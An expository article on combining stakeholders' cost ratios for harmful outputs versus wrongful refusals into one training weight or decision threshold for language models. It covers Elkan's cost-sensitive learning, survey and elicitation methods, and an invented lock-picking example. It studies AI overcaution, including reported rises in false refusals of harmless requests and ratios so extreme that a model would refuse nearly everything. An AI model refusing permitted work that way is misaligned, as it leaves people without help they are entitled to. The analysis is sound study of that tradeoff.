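# Combining stakeholders' conflicting cost ratios for harmful outputs and wrongful refusals into one training weight

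## What a cost ratio is and how it enters training

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer most requests and refuse some. A model can err by answering a request it should have refused or by refusing one it should have answered. Making a model more cautious generally reduces errors of the first kind and increases errors of the second. Whoever sets the level of caution therefore also decides, knowingly or not, how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other. Developers, users, regulators and people outside the conversation disagree about this number. Combining their answers into one number draws on cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that handles cases where some errors are worse than others, and on the economic theory of voting and bargaining.

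### The two errors and their relative cost

A harmful output is an answer the model should not have given because of the harm it does or enables. A wrongful refusal is a refusal of a request the model should have answered. A response can be a refusal without saying "I can't help with that". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety training leads to false refusals, instructed its human raters to also count responses that looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted, or that dwelt on risks and gave irrelevant advice.

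In the constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic writes that the risks of overcaution are "just as real" to it as those of harm. The harms it lists are injury to users, third parties and society, and legal, reputational, political and financial damage to the company. It lists the costs of refusal as people not getting information, legitimate work left undone, and damage to the case that a safe model can also be useful. Both kinds of cost can be real and still differ in size, and the cost ratio expresses how large one is relative to the other.

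The cost ratio, R, is the number of wrongful refusals that a party considers as bad as one harmful output. A party is anyone whose view might count. A party with R = 9 would accept up to nine wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful output.

Answering or refusing a request that may be harmful or harmless has four possible outcomes, each with its own cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that a single number is enough to make this kind of decision. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which action is best, and the formula for the best decision then leaves only one free quantity. For refusals, that quantity is R, which is how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse it, divided by how much worse it is to refuse a harmless request than to answer it. Elkan also warned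 that people easily measure the costs from different baselines. For example, a party that counts the user's missed benefit as a cost of refusing, and counts it again as a gain from answering, doubles the denominator and halves its R.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the model can see. Set the cost of a wrongful refusal at 1, so that a harmful output costs R, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Answering produces a harmful output with probability p, so its expected cost is pR. Refusing produces a wrongful refusal with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Refusing is the cheaper action when

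pR > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + R).

The quantity 1/(1 + R) is the decision threshold. The rule comes from Elkan's general treatment of two-class problems, and following it often means acting against the more probable reading of a case. In his example, a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to decide when a donated kidney should bypass the standard waiting list. It sets the cost of a needless bypass at β and the cost of possibly wasting the organ at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + β). With β = 0.5, a kidney stays on the list only if the chance of an early acceptance there is at least two thirds.

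Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, because the model's way of responding works as a policy towards all of them. If p, the share of these requests that are harmful, is 0.05, then 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. Refusing everyone would prevent 50 harmful outputs but cause 950 wrongful refusals, or 19 for each harmful output prevented. A party with R above 19 therefore prefers to refuse them all. The threshold formula gives the same result, since 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05.

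### Five parties and one request

The following example and its numbers are invented. Five parties have an interest in how a model handles questions about opening locks without a key. The model receives one such question, and 5% of the people who would send it in those words intend a burglary. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.95 for every party, where 1 is the cost that party assigns to one wrongful refusal.

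| Party | R | Decision threshold | Expected cost of answering | Preferred action at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional users | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Answer |
| General users | 4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Answer |
| Developer | 9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Answer |
| Regulator | 99 | 0.01 | 4.95 | Refuse |
| Affected third parties | 999 | 0.001 | 49.95 | Refuse |

Each group's ratio is easy to explain. Professional users, here locksmiths and security testers, lose working time with every refusal and may think that a burglar could find the answer elsewhere. General users run into refusals less often and have homes that could be burgled. The developer loses customers over wrongful refusals and faces lawsuits or bad press over harmful outputs. A regulator may have to explain a burglary in public but will seldom have to explain a refusal that nobody reported. Third parties, the people whose homes are broken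 into, bear the harm without receiving any of the answers.

At least one developer's stated policy implies ratios of 999 or more for some requests. Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use them to harm others. Refusing at p = 0.001 minimises expected cost only if R is at least 999, and refusing at one in a million requires an R of at least 999,999. The same passage allows other tasks even if most people asking for them mean harm, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit to the rest is large. This implies an R below 1. One party can therefore hold very different ratios for different kinds of request, though the five ratios in the example all concern the same kind.

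All five parties would answer requests below p = 0.001 and refuse those above p = 0.5, so they disagree only about the requests in between. This is consistent with how real models behave when something shifts their level of caution. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to text requests and found that several models refused more often, although the image carried no information about the request. On three of the four commercial models they tested, refusals of plainly neutral instructions changed by at most 2 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose by 23 to 51 points, also on three of the four.

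A single model cannot satisfy everyone on a request in the disputed range. A locksmith and a burglar may type the same words, and the model will treat them the same way unless the developer gives it information that tells them apart or lets chance decide. Parties with R below 19 would want it to answer the lock question, and parties with R above 19 would want it to refuse. The model's behaviour therefore favours some of the five parties over the others, even if the developer never wrote down a ratio.

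### Training weight and decision threshold

A chosen R can act at two points, during training or afterwards. The simplest case is a classifier that reads a request and outputs a number q, its estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. Ordinary training uses the logarithmic loss, which is −log q for each harmful example and −log(1 − q) for each harmless one. Over many similar requests, the output with the lowest average loss is q = p, the true share of harmful ones. With a training weight of R, the loss on harmful examples becomes −R log q, while the loss on harmless ones stays as it was. The best output is then

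q = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p).

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for any number of classes. For the lock question, the developer's weight of 9 turns a true probability of 0.05 into an output of 0.32, and the regulator's weight of 99 turns it into 0.84. If the system refuses whenever the output exceeds 0.5, it lets the question through under the developer's weight and blocks it under the regulator's, as in the table. In general, the weighted output exceeds 0.5 exactly when p exceeds 1/(1 + R).

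The other method does not change the loss. The developer trains the classifier to estimate p as well as it can, then compares the estimate for each request with 1/(1 + R). The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), the guide to a machine-learning software package, explains that this method requires a model that outputs probabilities and does not use costs during training. Weighting does not require probabilities, and a developer whose software does not accept weights can get a similar effect by duplicating or deleting examples.

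Elkan's first theorem connects the two routes. Suppose that a learning method normally cuts at a probability p₀ and the desired threshold is p*. The developer should then multiply the number, or the weight, of the negative examples (here the harmless requests) by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀].

With p₀ = 0.5 and p* = 1/(1 + R), the factor is 1/R. Weighting harmless examples by 1/R has the same effect on the best output as weighting harmful ones by R, because only the relative weight matters. R should be applied only once. A developer who trains with a weight of 99 and also lowers the threshold on the weighted output to 0.01 has applied the ratio twice, and the system will start refusing at a true probability of harm of about 1 in 9,800, as if R were 9,801.

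In theory the two routes lead to the same decisions, but Elkan recommended the second, which is to learn from the data as they are and then apply the threshold. He argued that rebalancing the examples had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods that were standard at the time. Autor and colleagues report that in two applications of neural networks, weighting during training gave worse results than adjusting the predictions afterwards. The second route is also more practical if the parties are likely to revise their ratios, because a threshold can be changed without retraining the model.

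The threshold route requires accurate probability estimates. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from a software library, uses records of 1,000 German borrowers and treats accepting a bad credit risk as five times as costly as rejecting a good one. Elkan's formula puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 0.17. (A comment in the example's code mistakenly gives 1/5, which is the threshold expressed as odds.) When the software searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost on data held back from training, it chose 0.02. The total cost on the test data was then 134, compared with 232 at the default threshold of 0.5. The formula is safe only for a model whose estimates match the actual frequencies, and a search on a small data set can also land some way from the best threshold.

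In a language model, R is perhaps easiest to picture as part of a reward. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, the developer can subtract R for each harmful output and 1 for each wrongful refusal. The model then maximises its expected reward by refusing exactly when pR exceeds 1 − p. It doesn't have to output a probability, so there may be no number to compare with a threshold afterwards. A developer who wants such a number has to add a component that scores requests or responses. *RISA* (2026), a method that inspects a model's response before choosing what to do with it, has such a refusal threshold. Raising the threshold cut wrongful refusals slightly but could weaken protection against harmful prompts. No single hand-picked value could replace separate calibration for each model.

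### Error rates and class balance

A cost ratio does not predict the ratio of errors that will occur, though people often read it that way and take R = 9 to mean nine wrongful refusals for every harmful output. The same misreading has a long history in law. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, and many readers take this to mean that jurors should convict only when they are at least 91% certain of guilt. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) rejects the belief that this threshold will produce ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction. The threshold can produce any ratio, depending on how well juries tell guilty from innocent and how many defendants are guilty.

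The same holds for refusals. At the developer's threshold of 0.1, a model that receives 9,000 requests with p = 0.01 and 1,000 with p = 0.3 answers the first group, producing 90 harmful outputs, and refuses the second, producing 700 wrongful refusals. If the first group grows to 9,900 requests and the second shrinks to 100, the same model with the same threshold produces 99 harmful outputs and 70 wrongful refusals. Both error rates change: the share of harmful requests answered rises from 23% to 77%, and the share of harmless requests refused falls from 7% to 0.7%. R is 9 in both cases. It sets the tradeoff at the threshold, where refusing ten requests with p = 0.1 prevents one harmful output and causes nine wrongful refusals on average.

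Figures from Zhang and colleagues show how much the two ratios can differ. On one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image raised refusals of borderline but harmless requests by 51 percentage points and cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 18 points. The ratio of the two changes is about 2.8, but the R above which a party should accept the shift also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of 10,000 such requests are harmful, the image causes about 5,050 additional wrongful refusals and prevents 18 harmful outputs, so the break-even ratio is about 280. It is 26 if 10% of requests are harmful and 2,800 if 0.1% are. Of the five invented parties, the regulator and the third parties would accept the shift at 10%, only the third parties would at 1%, and none would at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how common harmful requests are in real traffic, so they report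 the two changes side by side rather than as a single ratio.

Costs are also often confused with class balance, the proportion of harmful to harmless examples in the training data. Harmful requests are often the rare class, and engineers routinely give the rare class a larger weight so that both classes have equal total weight. Margineantu argued in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* that the main problem with such data is usually the unequal cost of the errors, not the imbalance itself. Autor and colleagues also distinguish the two, and note that whether balancing weights give the right decisions depends on the preferences at stake and on the data the model will receive in use.

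Suppose that 1% of the training examples are harmful, as in the traffic the model will later receive. Balancing the classes means weighting each harmful example 99 times as heavily as a harmless one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system will refuse whenever p exceeds 0.01. If the developer in the example, whose own ratio is 9, balanced the classes as a routine data-preparation step, the result would be the regulator's model.

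If a training set is built to be half harmful, a classifier trained on it without weights will overestimate p on ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are less common. Elkan's second theorem gives the correction for this change in base rate. For example, if harmful requests make up 1% of actual use, a request that scores 0.5 under the half-and-half training set has a true probability of only 0.01 of being harmful. A party should compare this corrected figure with 1/(1 + R).

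## Asking parties for their ratios

A developer needs an R from each party before it can compare a probability of harm with 1/(1 + R), but few people have such a number ready. A survey can ask for the number outright or infer it from people's choices between hypothetical models. Researchers have tried these methods on related problems, including passenger screening, hiring and factual mistakes by language models. None of these studies asked people how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful output, so they provide evidence about the methods but not ratios that a developer could use in training.

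### Direct questions

The shortest method is to ask a single question. For the lock example, it could be: "An assistant explains to a burglar how to open a lock without a key. How many locksmiths would it have to turn away before the refusals together were as bad as that one answer?" The reply is R. The interviewer should also say what the burglar does next, because a respondent who pictures a completed burglary will give a higher number than one who pictures a burglar who never uses the instructions.

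A second way to word the question is to ask for the decision threshold: "A group of people send the assistant the same question, and one of them is a burglar. How large must the group be before the assistant should answer them all?" If the answer is N, the threshold is 1/N and R is N − 1, so someone with R = 9 should name a group of ten.

The interviewer can also reverse the first question by asking how many answered burglars would be as bad as 100 refused locksmiths. A respondent whose first answer gave R = 9 should say about 11 to be consistent. If they say 50, the second answer implies an R of only 2, and the interviewer can show them both answers and ask which one to keep.

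Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, argues that people are often inaccurate when asked for absolute values, and recommends asking them to compare two options instead. Direct questions are still quick to ask, and the interviewer can use a rough first answer as the starting point for a slower method.

### The highest tolerable error rate

Many people find it easier to set a limit on one kind of error. For example, an interviewer could ask, "Out of every 100 harmless requests, how many refusals would you accept from an assistant that also refuses to help burglars?" Converting this tolerated error rate into R requires one more piece of information.

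If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, raising the refusal rate on the harmless ones from 4% to 5% adds 99 wrongful refusals. If that increase prevents 11 harmful outputs, a respondent who tolerates a rate of up to 5% has accepted 9 wrongful refusals per harmful output prevented. With a weaker model, the same increase might prevent only one harmful output, and the respondent would have accepted 99. The same tolerated rate would fit the developer's ratio in one case and the regulator's in the other. To recover R, the interviewer has to tell respondents how many harmful outputs the last few refusals prevent.

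Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, used a more elaborate version of this method. EU law requires airlines to pass passenger records to the authorities, who screen them automatically for possible terrorists and serious criminals. In April 2023, 1,550 adults in Finland answered questions about such screening, 772 about air travel and 778 about sea travel.

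Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers. The system had flagged some of them, and police officers had then checked those passengers by hand. The number of real threats the officers found varied at random from 0 to 4, and the number of false alarms from 1 to 30. The respondent then chose whether to prioritize identifying criminal threats, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts.

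Each choice puts bounds on the respondent's limit. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose security has a limit above 10 and up to 200, the total number of passengers, while someone who chose privacy has a limit below 10. The researchers assumed that the limits follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and looked for the one that best fitted all the intervals.

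For air travel, the estimated limit was 25.8 false alarms per 200 passengers (12.9%), with a 95% confidence interval from 23.2 to 28.5. For sea travel, it was 22.1 (11.1%), with an interval from 19.6 to 24.6. Women's limits were 28.8% higher than men's for both kinds of travel.

These estimates are close to 30, the largest number of false alarms that any respondent saw. For women asked about air travel, the confidence interval extends to 33. Estimates at the upper end therefore depend partly on the assumed bell curve. Each respondent also made only one choice, so the method describes a population but provides little information about any one person.

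The survey left out missed threats, which is the bigger obstacle to using these figures as cost ratios. Wernick and colleagues explain that nobody can count the threats a system misses in actual use. Respondents weighed a known number of false alarms against an unspecified gain in security, so their answers don't determine R. A survey about refusals could include misses, because a developer can test a model on requests known to be harmful and count how many it answers.

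### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and the analyst infers how much each feature matters to them. A question about refusals could read: "In 10,000 requests, model A gives 30 harmful outputs and 200 wrongful refusals. Model B gives 20 harmful outputs and 400 wrongful refusals. Which would you rather have?" Choosing model B prevents 10 harmful outputs but adds 200 wrongful refusals, or 20 for each harmful output prevented. A respondent with R = 9 should choose A, and one with R = 99 should choose B. The next questions vary the number of added refusals per harmful output prevented.

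People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the usual analysis gives each model a value and assumes that the better one wins more often. With H harmful outputs and W wrongful refusals, the value is

V = −αH − βW,

and the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + exp(V_B − V_A)). The analyst finds the α and β that make the observed choices most likely, and R is α/β. If α is 0.09 and β is 0.01, then R is 9, model A has a value of −4.7 and model B has −5.8. The respondent will choose A about 75% of the time. Doubling both coefficients raises this to 90% but leaves R at 9. The method thus separates what a person prefers from how steadily the person answers.

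Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, ran such an experiment on software that predicts which job applicants an employer will hire. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 837 of the 1,100 who responded. Each participant answered twenty questions. Each question showed a table of ten applicants with their race, their level of expertise, whether the employer had actually hired them, and the predictions of two hypothetical models. The participant then picked the model they thought was better.

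The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each person valued seven measures of performance and fairness, then sorted the participants into five clusters. The largest, with 377 people, cared about specificity, the share of rejected applicants whose rejection the model predicted, and gave a low value to precision, the share of predicted hires that happened. The second largest, with 368 people, had the opposite priorities. Only the other three clusters, with 41, 29 and 22 people, had distinct views on fairness.

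The experiment does not yield a cost ratio, even with a small change to the analysis. In each question, the two models disagreed about only two of the ten applicants and were both right about the other eight, so they made two errors in total. Such a question can show whether someone minds a wrongly predicted hire more than a wrongly predicted rejection, but not how much more, because no question traded nine errors of one kind for one of the other. Someone with a ratio of 9 would make the same choices as someone with a ratio of 99. Questions with counts per 10,000 requests avoid this problem, although they are more abstract than a table of ten people.

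Twenty choices are also few for estimating seven values, especially when the measures overlap. For example, one more correctly predicted hire raises accuracy, sensitivity and precision at once. Yokota and Nakao acknowledge they could not tell whether some participants cared about finding suitable applicants in general or about finding them equally often among Black and White applicants. An experiment with only two features, H and W, would need fewer answers from each person.

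### Best-worst scaling and model judges

Best-worst scaling shows respondents several items and asks only for the two extremes. For refusals, an interviewer could list four events and ask which is the worst and which is the least bad:

- a burglar learns how to open a lock
- a locksmith gets no answer to the same question
- a nurse gets no answer about the maximum dose of a medicine
- a stalker learns someone's home address

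A respondent who picks the stalker as the worst and the locksmith as the least bad has ordered five of the six pairs with two answers, leaving only the burglar and the nurse to be ordered. By repeating this over many overlapping sets, the analyst can place hundreds of events on one scale.

The usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every event a score η. The odds that people judge event i worse than event j are exp(η_i − η_j). If nine in ten respondents judge the burglar's case worse than the locksmith's, the odds are 9 to 1 and the scores differ by about 2.2.

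Those odds measure how reliably people rank one event above the other, so they shouldn't be read as R = 9. If everyone agreed that the burglar's case was slightly worse, the odds would be enormous even though the two harms were nearly equal. If nine people thought one event was a thousand times worse and a tenth thought it was slightly better, the odds would still be 9 to 1. Best-worst scaling gives a dependable order, but turning that order into a ratio of costs requires a further assumption.

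Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) make that assumption in *UtilityBench*. They wanted a cost for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 test questions for language models. Half have answers that a program or a reader can check, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half cannot be answered as they stand, for example because they rest on a false premise, so the right response is to decline. The harm comes from people relying on incorrect answers, not from people using correct answers to hurt others.

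Language models did the judging. They looked at 18,750 sets of four questions and picked, in each set, the question on which a wrong answer would have the greatest consequences for an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the question on which it would have the least. Two models judged each set, a third joined if they disagreed, and two more from a costlier group joined if there was still no majority. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and set the cost of a wrong answer to question i at

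L_i = 2 exp(η_i − median η).

The costs run from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1. The researchers, not the judges, chose the factor of 2, because people who gamble for money tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. They also set C, the cost of a needless refusal, at 2 for every question. They interpret C as the extra work that customer support or another system has to do when a model refuses.

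In their scoring, a correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a needless refusal loses C points. Answering a question that called for refusal is therefore 1 + L points worse than declining it, and declining an answerable question is 1 + C points worse than answering it correctly. Elkan's definition then gives

R = (1 + L)/(1 + C).

For the median question R is 3/3, or 1, and for the most serious question it is about 35. With C = 8 these ratios would fall to one third and about 12, and with C = 0.5 they would rise to 2 and about 70, even if the model judges' assessments stayed the same. The judges determine which questions are more serious, but how a wrong answer compares with a refusal, which a developer would want to learn from the parties, depends on the researchers' two choices.

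Lei and colleagues tested how much the second choice matters by rescoring 20 models at values of C from 0 to 64. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, but it changed noticeably from 8 and substantially from 16, with high values favouring models that attempt more questions. A developer that borrowed the costs would have to justify its own C.

The researchers also compared the model judges with people. They gave each of 1,500 sets of four questions to three people from a group of 25 master's and doctoral students. The students' and models' rankings of the same 1,500 questions had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be an identical order. A shared belief that medical questions are riskier than trivia doesn't fully explain this agreement, because when the researchers shuffled the models' scores within each source of questions 9,999 times, no shuffle produced a correlation as high.

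But a rank correlation doesn't measure the distance between items. If the students had rated the worst errors a million times as bad as the mildest, and the models had rated them only a hundred times as bad, the correlation could still be 0.71. Nobody asked the students to compare a wrong answer with a refusal. The 25 students, who came from research degrees, are also not a sample of users, regulators or affected third parties.

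Pooling also hides disagreement. The students often disagreed about the same potential harm, and their combined ranking came closer to the models' ranking as the researchers added more judgments. Pooling suits a benchmark that needs one cost per question, but not a developer who wants to know how far locksmiths and burglary victims differ. Although model judges cannot show what any party would accept, they could sort a large collection of requests by seriousness so that people only need to compare a few from each level.

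### Comparing classifiers and narrowing the range

Hiranandani and co-workers introduced metric elicitation in 2019. In this method, people compare two whole classifiers by their errors, and each answer determines the next pair. The thesis gives the example of a doctor who has a sense of how the side effects of treating a healthy patient compare with the risk of leaving a sick one untreated, but has never put a number on it.

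Koyejo, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, writes the respondent's hidden score for a classifier as

1 − (a₁FP + a₂FN).

For refusals, FP is the share of all requests that are harmless and refused, and FN is the share that are harmful and answered. R is then a₂/a₁. The method recovers only this ratio, as Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) point out in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*.

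Koyejo offers three classifiers that can serve as a sample question. Translated to refusals, the first refuses 90% of harmless requests and answers 5% of harmful ones. The second refuses 50% and answers 1%, and the third refuses 10% and answers 20%. The second makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first, so nobody who cares only about these errors should pick the first. The choice between the second and third depends on R, the cost of answering a harmful request divided by the cost of refusing a harmless one, and on the share of requests that are harmful. If half are harmful, a respondent should prefer the second classifier when R is above 2.1. If 1% are harmful, the threshold is 208.

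The developer in the lock example, with R = 9, would prefer the cautious classifier in the first case and the permissive one in the second. An interviewer who shows only percentages will not know which case the respondent had in mind. Showing counts per 100,000 requests removes this ambiguity.

The interviewer should also offer only classifiers that a developer could build. If mixtures of classifiers count as well, the achievable combinations of errors form a convex region, and the best classifier for any R lies on its edge. A respondent's score rises to a single peak and then falls as the classifiers along this edge go from permissive to cautious. The interviewer can therefore find the peak by binary search, asking the respondent to compare two neighbouring classifiers and discarding the side that the answer rules out.

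The developer with R = 9 illustrates the steps, again with invented numbers. The interviewer knows only that R lies between 1 and 10,000, and first asks the developer to choose between two models. Per 100,000 requests, the first model gives 40 harmful outputs and 2,000 wrongful refusals, and the second gives 30 and 3,000. The second model prevents 10 harmful outputs but adds 1,000 wrongful refusals, or 100 for each harmful output prevented. The developer chooses the first model, so R is below 100. Each later question uses the exchange rate at the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

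| Question | Extra refusals per harmful output prevented | Developer prefers | Range left for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Fewer refusals | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 10 | Fewer refusals | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 3.2 | Fewer harmful outputs | 3.2 to 10 |
| 4 | 5.6 | Fewer harmful outputs | 5.6 to 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | Fewer harmful outputs | 7.5 to 10 |

Each question halves the remaining range, so five answers narrow a range of four orders of magnitude to one whose highest value is a third larger than its lowest. Ten answers would bring that gap below 1%. The number of questions therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and Hiranandani proves that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better.

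Published versions need more questions. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) search for a weight m between 0 and 1, which gives the ratio between the weights as m/(1 − m) or its inverse. Their program divides the range into quarters, compares the classifiers that are best at the five points bounding those quarters, and keeps half of the range. Each step takes four comparisons, and ten steps bring the range below 0.001, so each ratio takes 40 comparisons. They used 120 comparisons to recover three ratios and 200 to recover five. A computer supplied all the answers, so the experiment shows that the search works but not that people would be willing to answer so many questions.

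Searching on m is also less precise for large ratios than for small ones. A final range of about 0.001 in m puts the developer's R between 8.9 and 9.0 and the regulator's between 92 and 101, but it puts the third parties' R, which is 999, between 511 and 1,023. Searching on the logarithm of R, as in the table, gives everyone the same relative precision.

Real respondents make mistakes, and a wrong answer early on permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five are right only 59% of the time. Asking each question in three versions and taking the majority answer raises this to 87% but adds ten questions. Hiranandani proves that the search tolerates some noise in the answers, and also tested it on real users in a cancer-diagnosis setting. In the thesis, Hiranandani reports that the method recovered the users'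 preferred metric, but describes the study as preliminary and meant to test the assumptions and the workflow.

Searching on a logarithmic scale in this way seems the best of the methods for a developer that wants each party's R for one kind of request. It compares the two errors that matter, can handle ratios in the thousands, and produces a ratio for each individual.

### Framing, scale and extreme replies

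Any survey should include questions that check whether the answers mean what they appear to mean. Koyejo's first classifier can serve as a simple check of understanding because it is worse than the second on both errors. Respondents who choose it have misread the question or are weighing something else. Such checks can exclude many people. Yokota and Nakao excluded 189 of their 1,100 respondents for failing attention questions, and another 74 for other reasons.

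A framing effect is a change in people's answers when only the description changes. Interviewers can test for it by telling half of the respondents that a model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the other half that it answers 95%. The Finnish survey came close to such a test. Respondents accepted about 17% more false alarms at an airport than at a ferry terminal, although an innocent passenger faced the same consequences at both. Wernick and colleagues suggest that people are used to surveillance in air travel and may resist its spread to ships. That would be a real difference in opinion about the two settings, but the survey cannot separate it from an effect of wording. A developer should therefore expect R to depend on whether the question mentions a search engine, a shop or a school, and should name the setting in which the model will work.

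The wording of the Finnish choice may also have mattered. Respondents were choosing whether to put security or privacy first, and many people can do that without looking at the number of false alarms. It is harder to decide from general conviction whether to accept 100 wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful output.

Insensitivity to scale is a more serious problem for a ratio. Someone with R = 9 should accept 9 wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful output and 90 to prevent ten. If the person answers 20 both times, the implied ratio falls from 20 to 2, and neither figure deserves much trust. In the Finnish survey, the number of real threats in the story had no detectable effect on the number of false alarms that people accepted. Taken at face value, a limit of about 26 false alarms implies a ratio of 26 when the system finds one threat and 6.5 when it finds four.

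This evidence suggests insensitivity but does not prove it. Each respondent saw only one story, the number of threats never exceeded four, and the question was about future priorities, not the threats already found. Settling the matter for refusals would require surveying the same people about one, ten and a hundred harmful outputs.

Some respondents will say that no number of refusals could be as bad as one harmful output. Taken literally, this means an infinite R and a decision threshold of zero. The model would then have to refuse any request with the slightest chance of harm, which covers nearly everything people ask. A reply of zero means the model should answer even when harm is certain. An interviewer can explain the consequence and ask again, for example by asking whether the assistant should also refuse to explain how to replace a broken lock. Some people will then name a number.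 Others may keep their answer out of principle, or may be exaggerating to sway the final result.

A very large ratio is not necessarily absurd, as Anthropic's policy on the most dangerous tasks shows, so a survey needs a way to record extreme replies. A binary search that stops at 10,000 should report "above 10,000" rather than "10,000". If a respondent in a discrete choice experiment always picks the model with fewer harmful outputs, there is no finite best estimate of their α/β, and the software may return a huge number that depends on when it stopped calculating. The Finnish method records the same answer for a person with no limit as for a person whose limit is one false alarm above the number shown.

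### Who answers for third parties and regulators

Professional and general users are easy to find because they have accounts, but affected third parties don't, and they may never learn that a model played a part in what happened to them. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that an entire user population could act as the respondent. The developer would run two classifiers side by side and treat the one that gets more engagement as the preferred one. This would be convenient for assessing refusals, but it would leave out the people whose homes were burgled and count the burglar's satisfaction in favour of the permissive model.

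A sample of the general public does better, since anyone may become a victim, but it includes few people from small groups at high risk. The Finnish researchers matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 2.1% (about 33 people) described themselves as members of an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. If false alarms fall more heavily on such groups, the people with the most to lose had almost no influence on the estimate. The researchers say that the tolerated number may be lower where trust in the police is weaker or the population more diverse. They also suspect that respondents thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people.

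The same difficulty is greater in Yokota and Nakao's sample. They asked about the treatment of Black and White applicants, but only 3.1% of participants, about 26 people, were African American. Almost 95% of participants had developed machine-learning models.

The remedy is to recruit affected people deliberately. If 1% of households had a burglary last year, a random sample of 1,550 households would include about 16 of them, while a survey that recruits through victim support groups or insurers could reach several hundred. Researchers often reduce the weight of these extra respondents afterwards so that the sample matches the population, which is right for estimating public opinion. But if third parties count as a party with their own ratio, researchers should report their answers separately and without this reduction. The survey should also include people who faced the risk but escaped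 harm, because recent victims may judge it differently from others exposed to it.

A person's ratio may be hard to predict from a label such as "third party" or "user". Employers made up 53% of Yokota and Nakao's participants, 55% of the cluster that favoured specificity and 51% of the cluster that favoured precision, so knowing whether someone was an employer or an employee barely helped predict which error they minded. A developer that gives each party a single ratio should first check that people within the party resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Many people also belong to two parties, as users of the assistant and as third parties its outputs could harm, so the interviewer has to tell them in which capacity to answer.

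The difficulty with a regulator is that one official's answer doesn't carry the agency's authority. An official can complete a binary search in a few minutes, but the result is that official's own R, and a colleague might give a different one. Hiranandani proposes groups of ethicists or other relevant decision makers as respondents for choosing a measure of fairness. An agency could similarly appoint a panel and adopt its ratio as policy, which it could then defend in public and revise.

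The ratio can seldom be inferred from the law. Under the EU directive on passenger records, screening criteria should keep the number of wrongly identified innocent people "to a minimum", which does not specify how to weigh false alarms against missed criminals. Outsiders might infer a ratio from a regulator's past decisions, as they can from Anthropic's published policy, if they knew the error rates the regulator had accepted. They do not know these rates for passenger screening. Wernick and colleagues report that the directive does not oblige member states to disclose false positives or false negatives, and that Finnish law keeps the details of the software secret.

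## Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Parties with different ratios may disagree about what a harmful output leads to, or about how bad the consequences are. A stated R usually multiplies the two judgments. Let c be the chance that a harmful output leads to an injury that would not have happened without it, and let s be the severity of that injury, measured in wrongful refusals. Then

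R = c × s.

The formula counts a harmful output as bad only if it has consequences. A stakeholder who objects to helping a burglar even if the burglar never acts would have to add a term for that objection.

### A dispute that evidence could settle

Suppose a police adviser and a locksmith both consider one burglary as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals. The adviser believes that 1% of burglars who learn how to open a lock will carry out a burglary they could not otherwise have managed. The locksmith believes 0.1% will. Their cost ratios are therefore 100 and 10. Because 5% of the people who send the lock question are burglars, the break-even ratio is 19, so the adviser wants the model to refuse and the locksmith wants it to answer.

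The two stakeholders have the same values, so their cost ratios would converge if their estimates of c did. Police records of how many burglars pick locks, or interviews with convicted burglars about where they learned to do it, could bring those estimates together.

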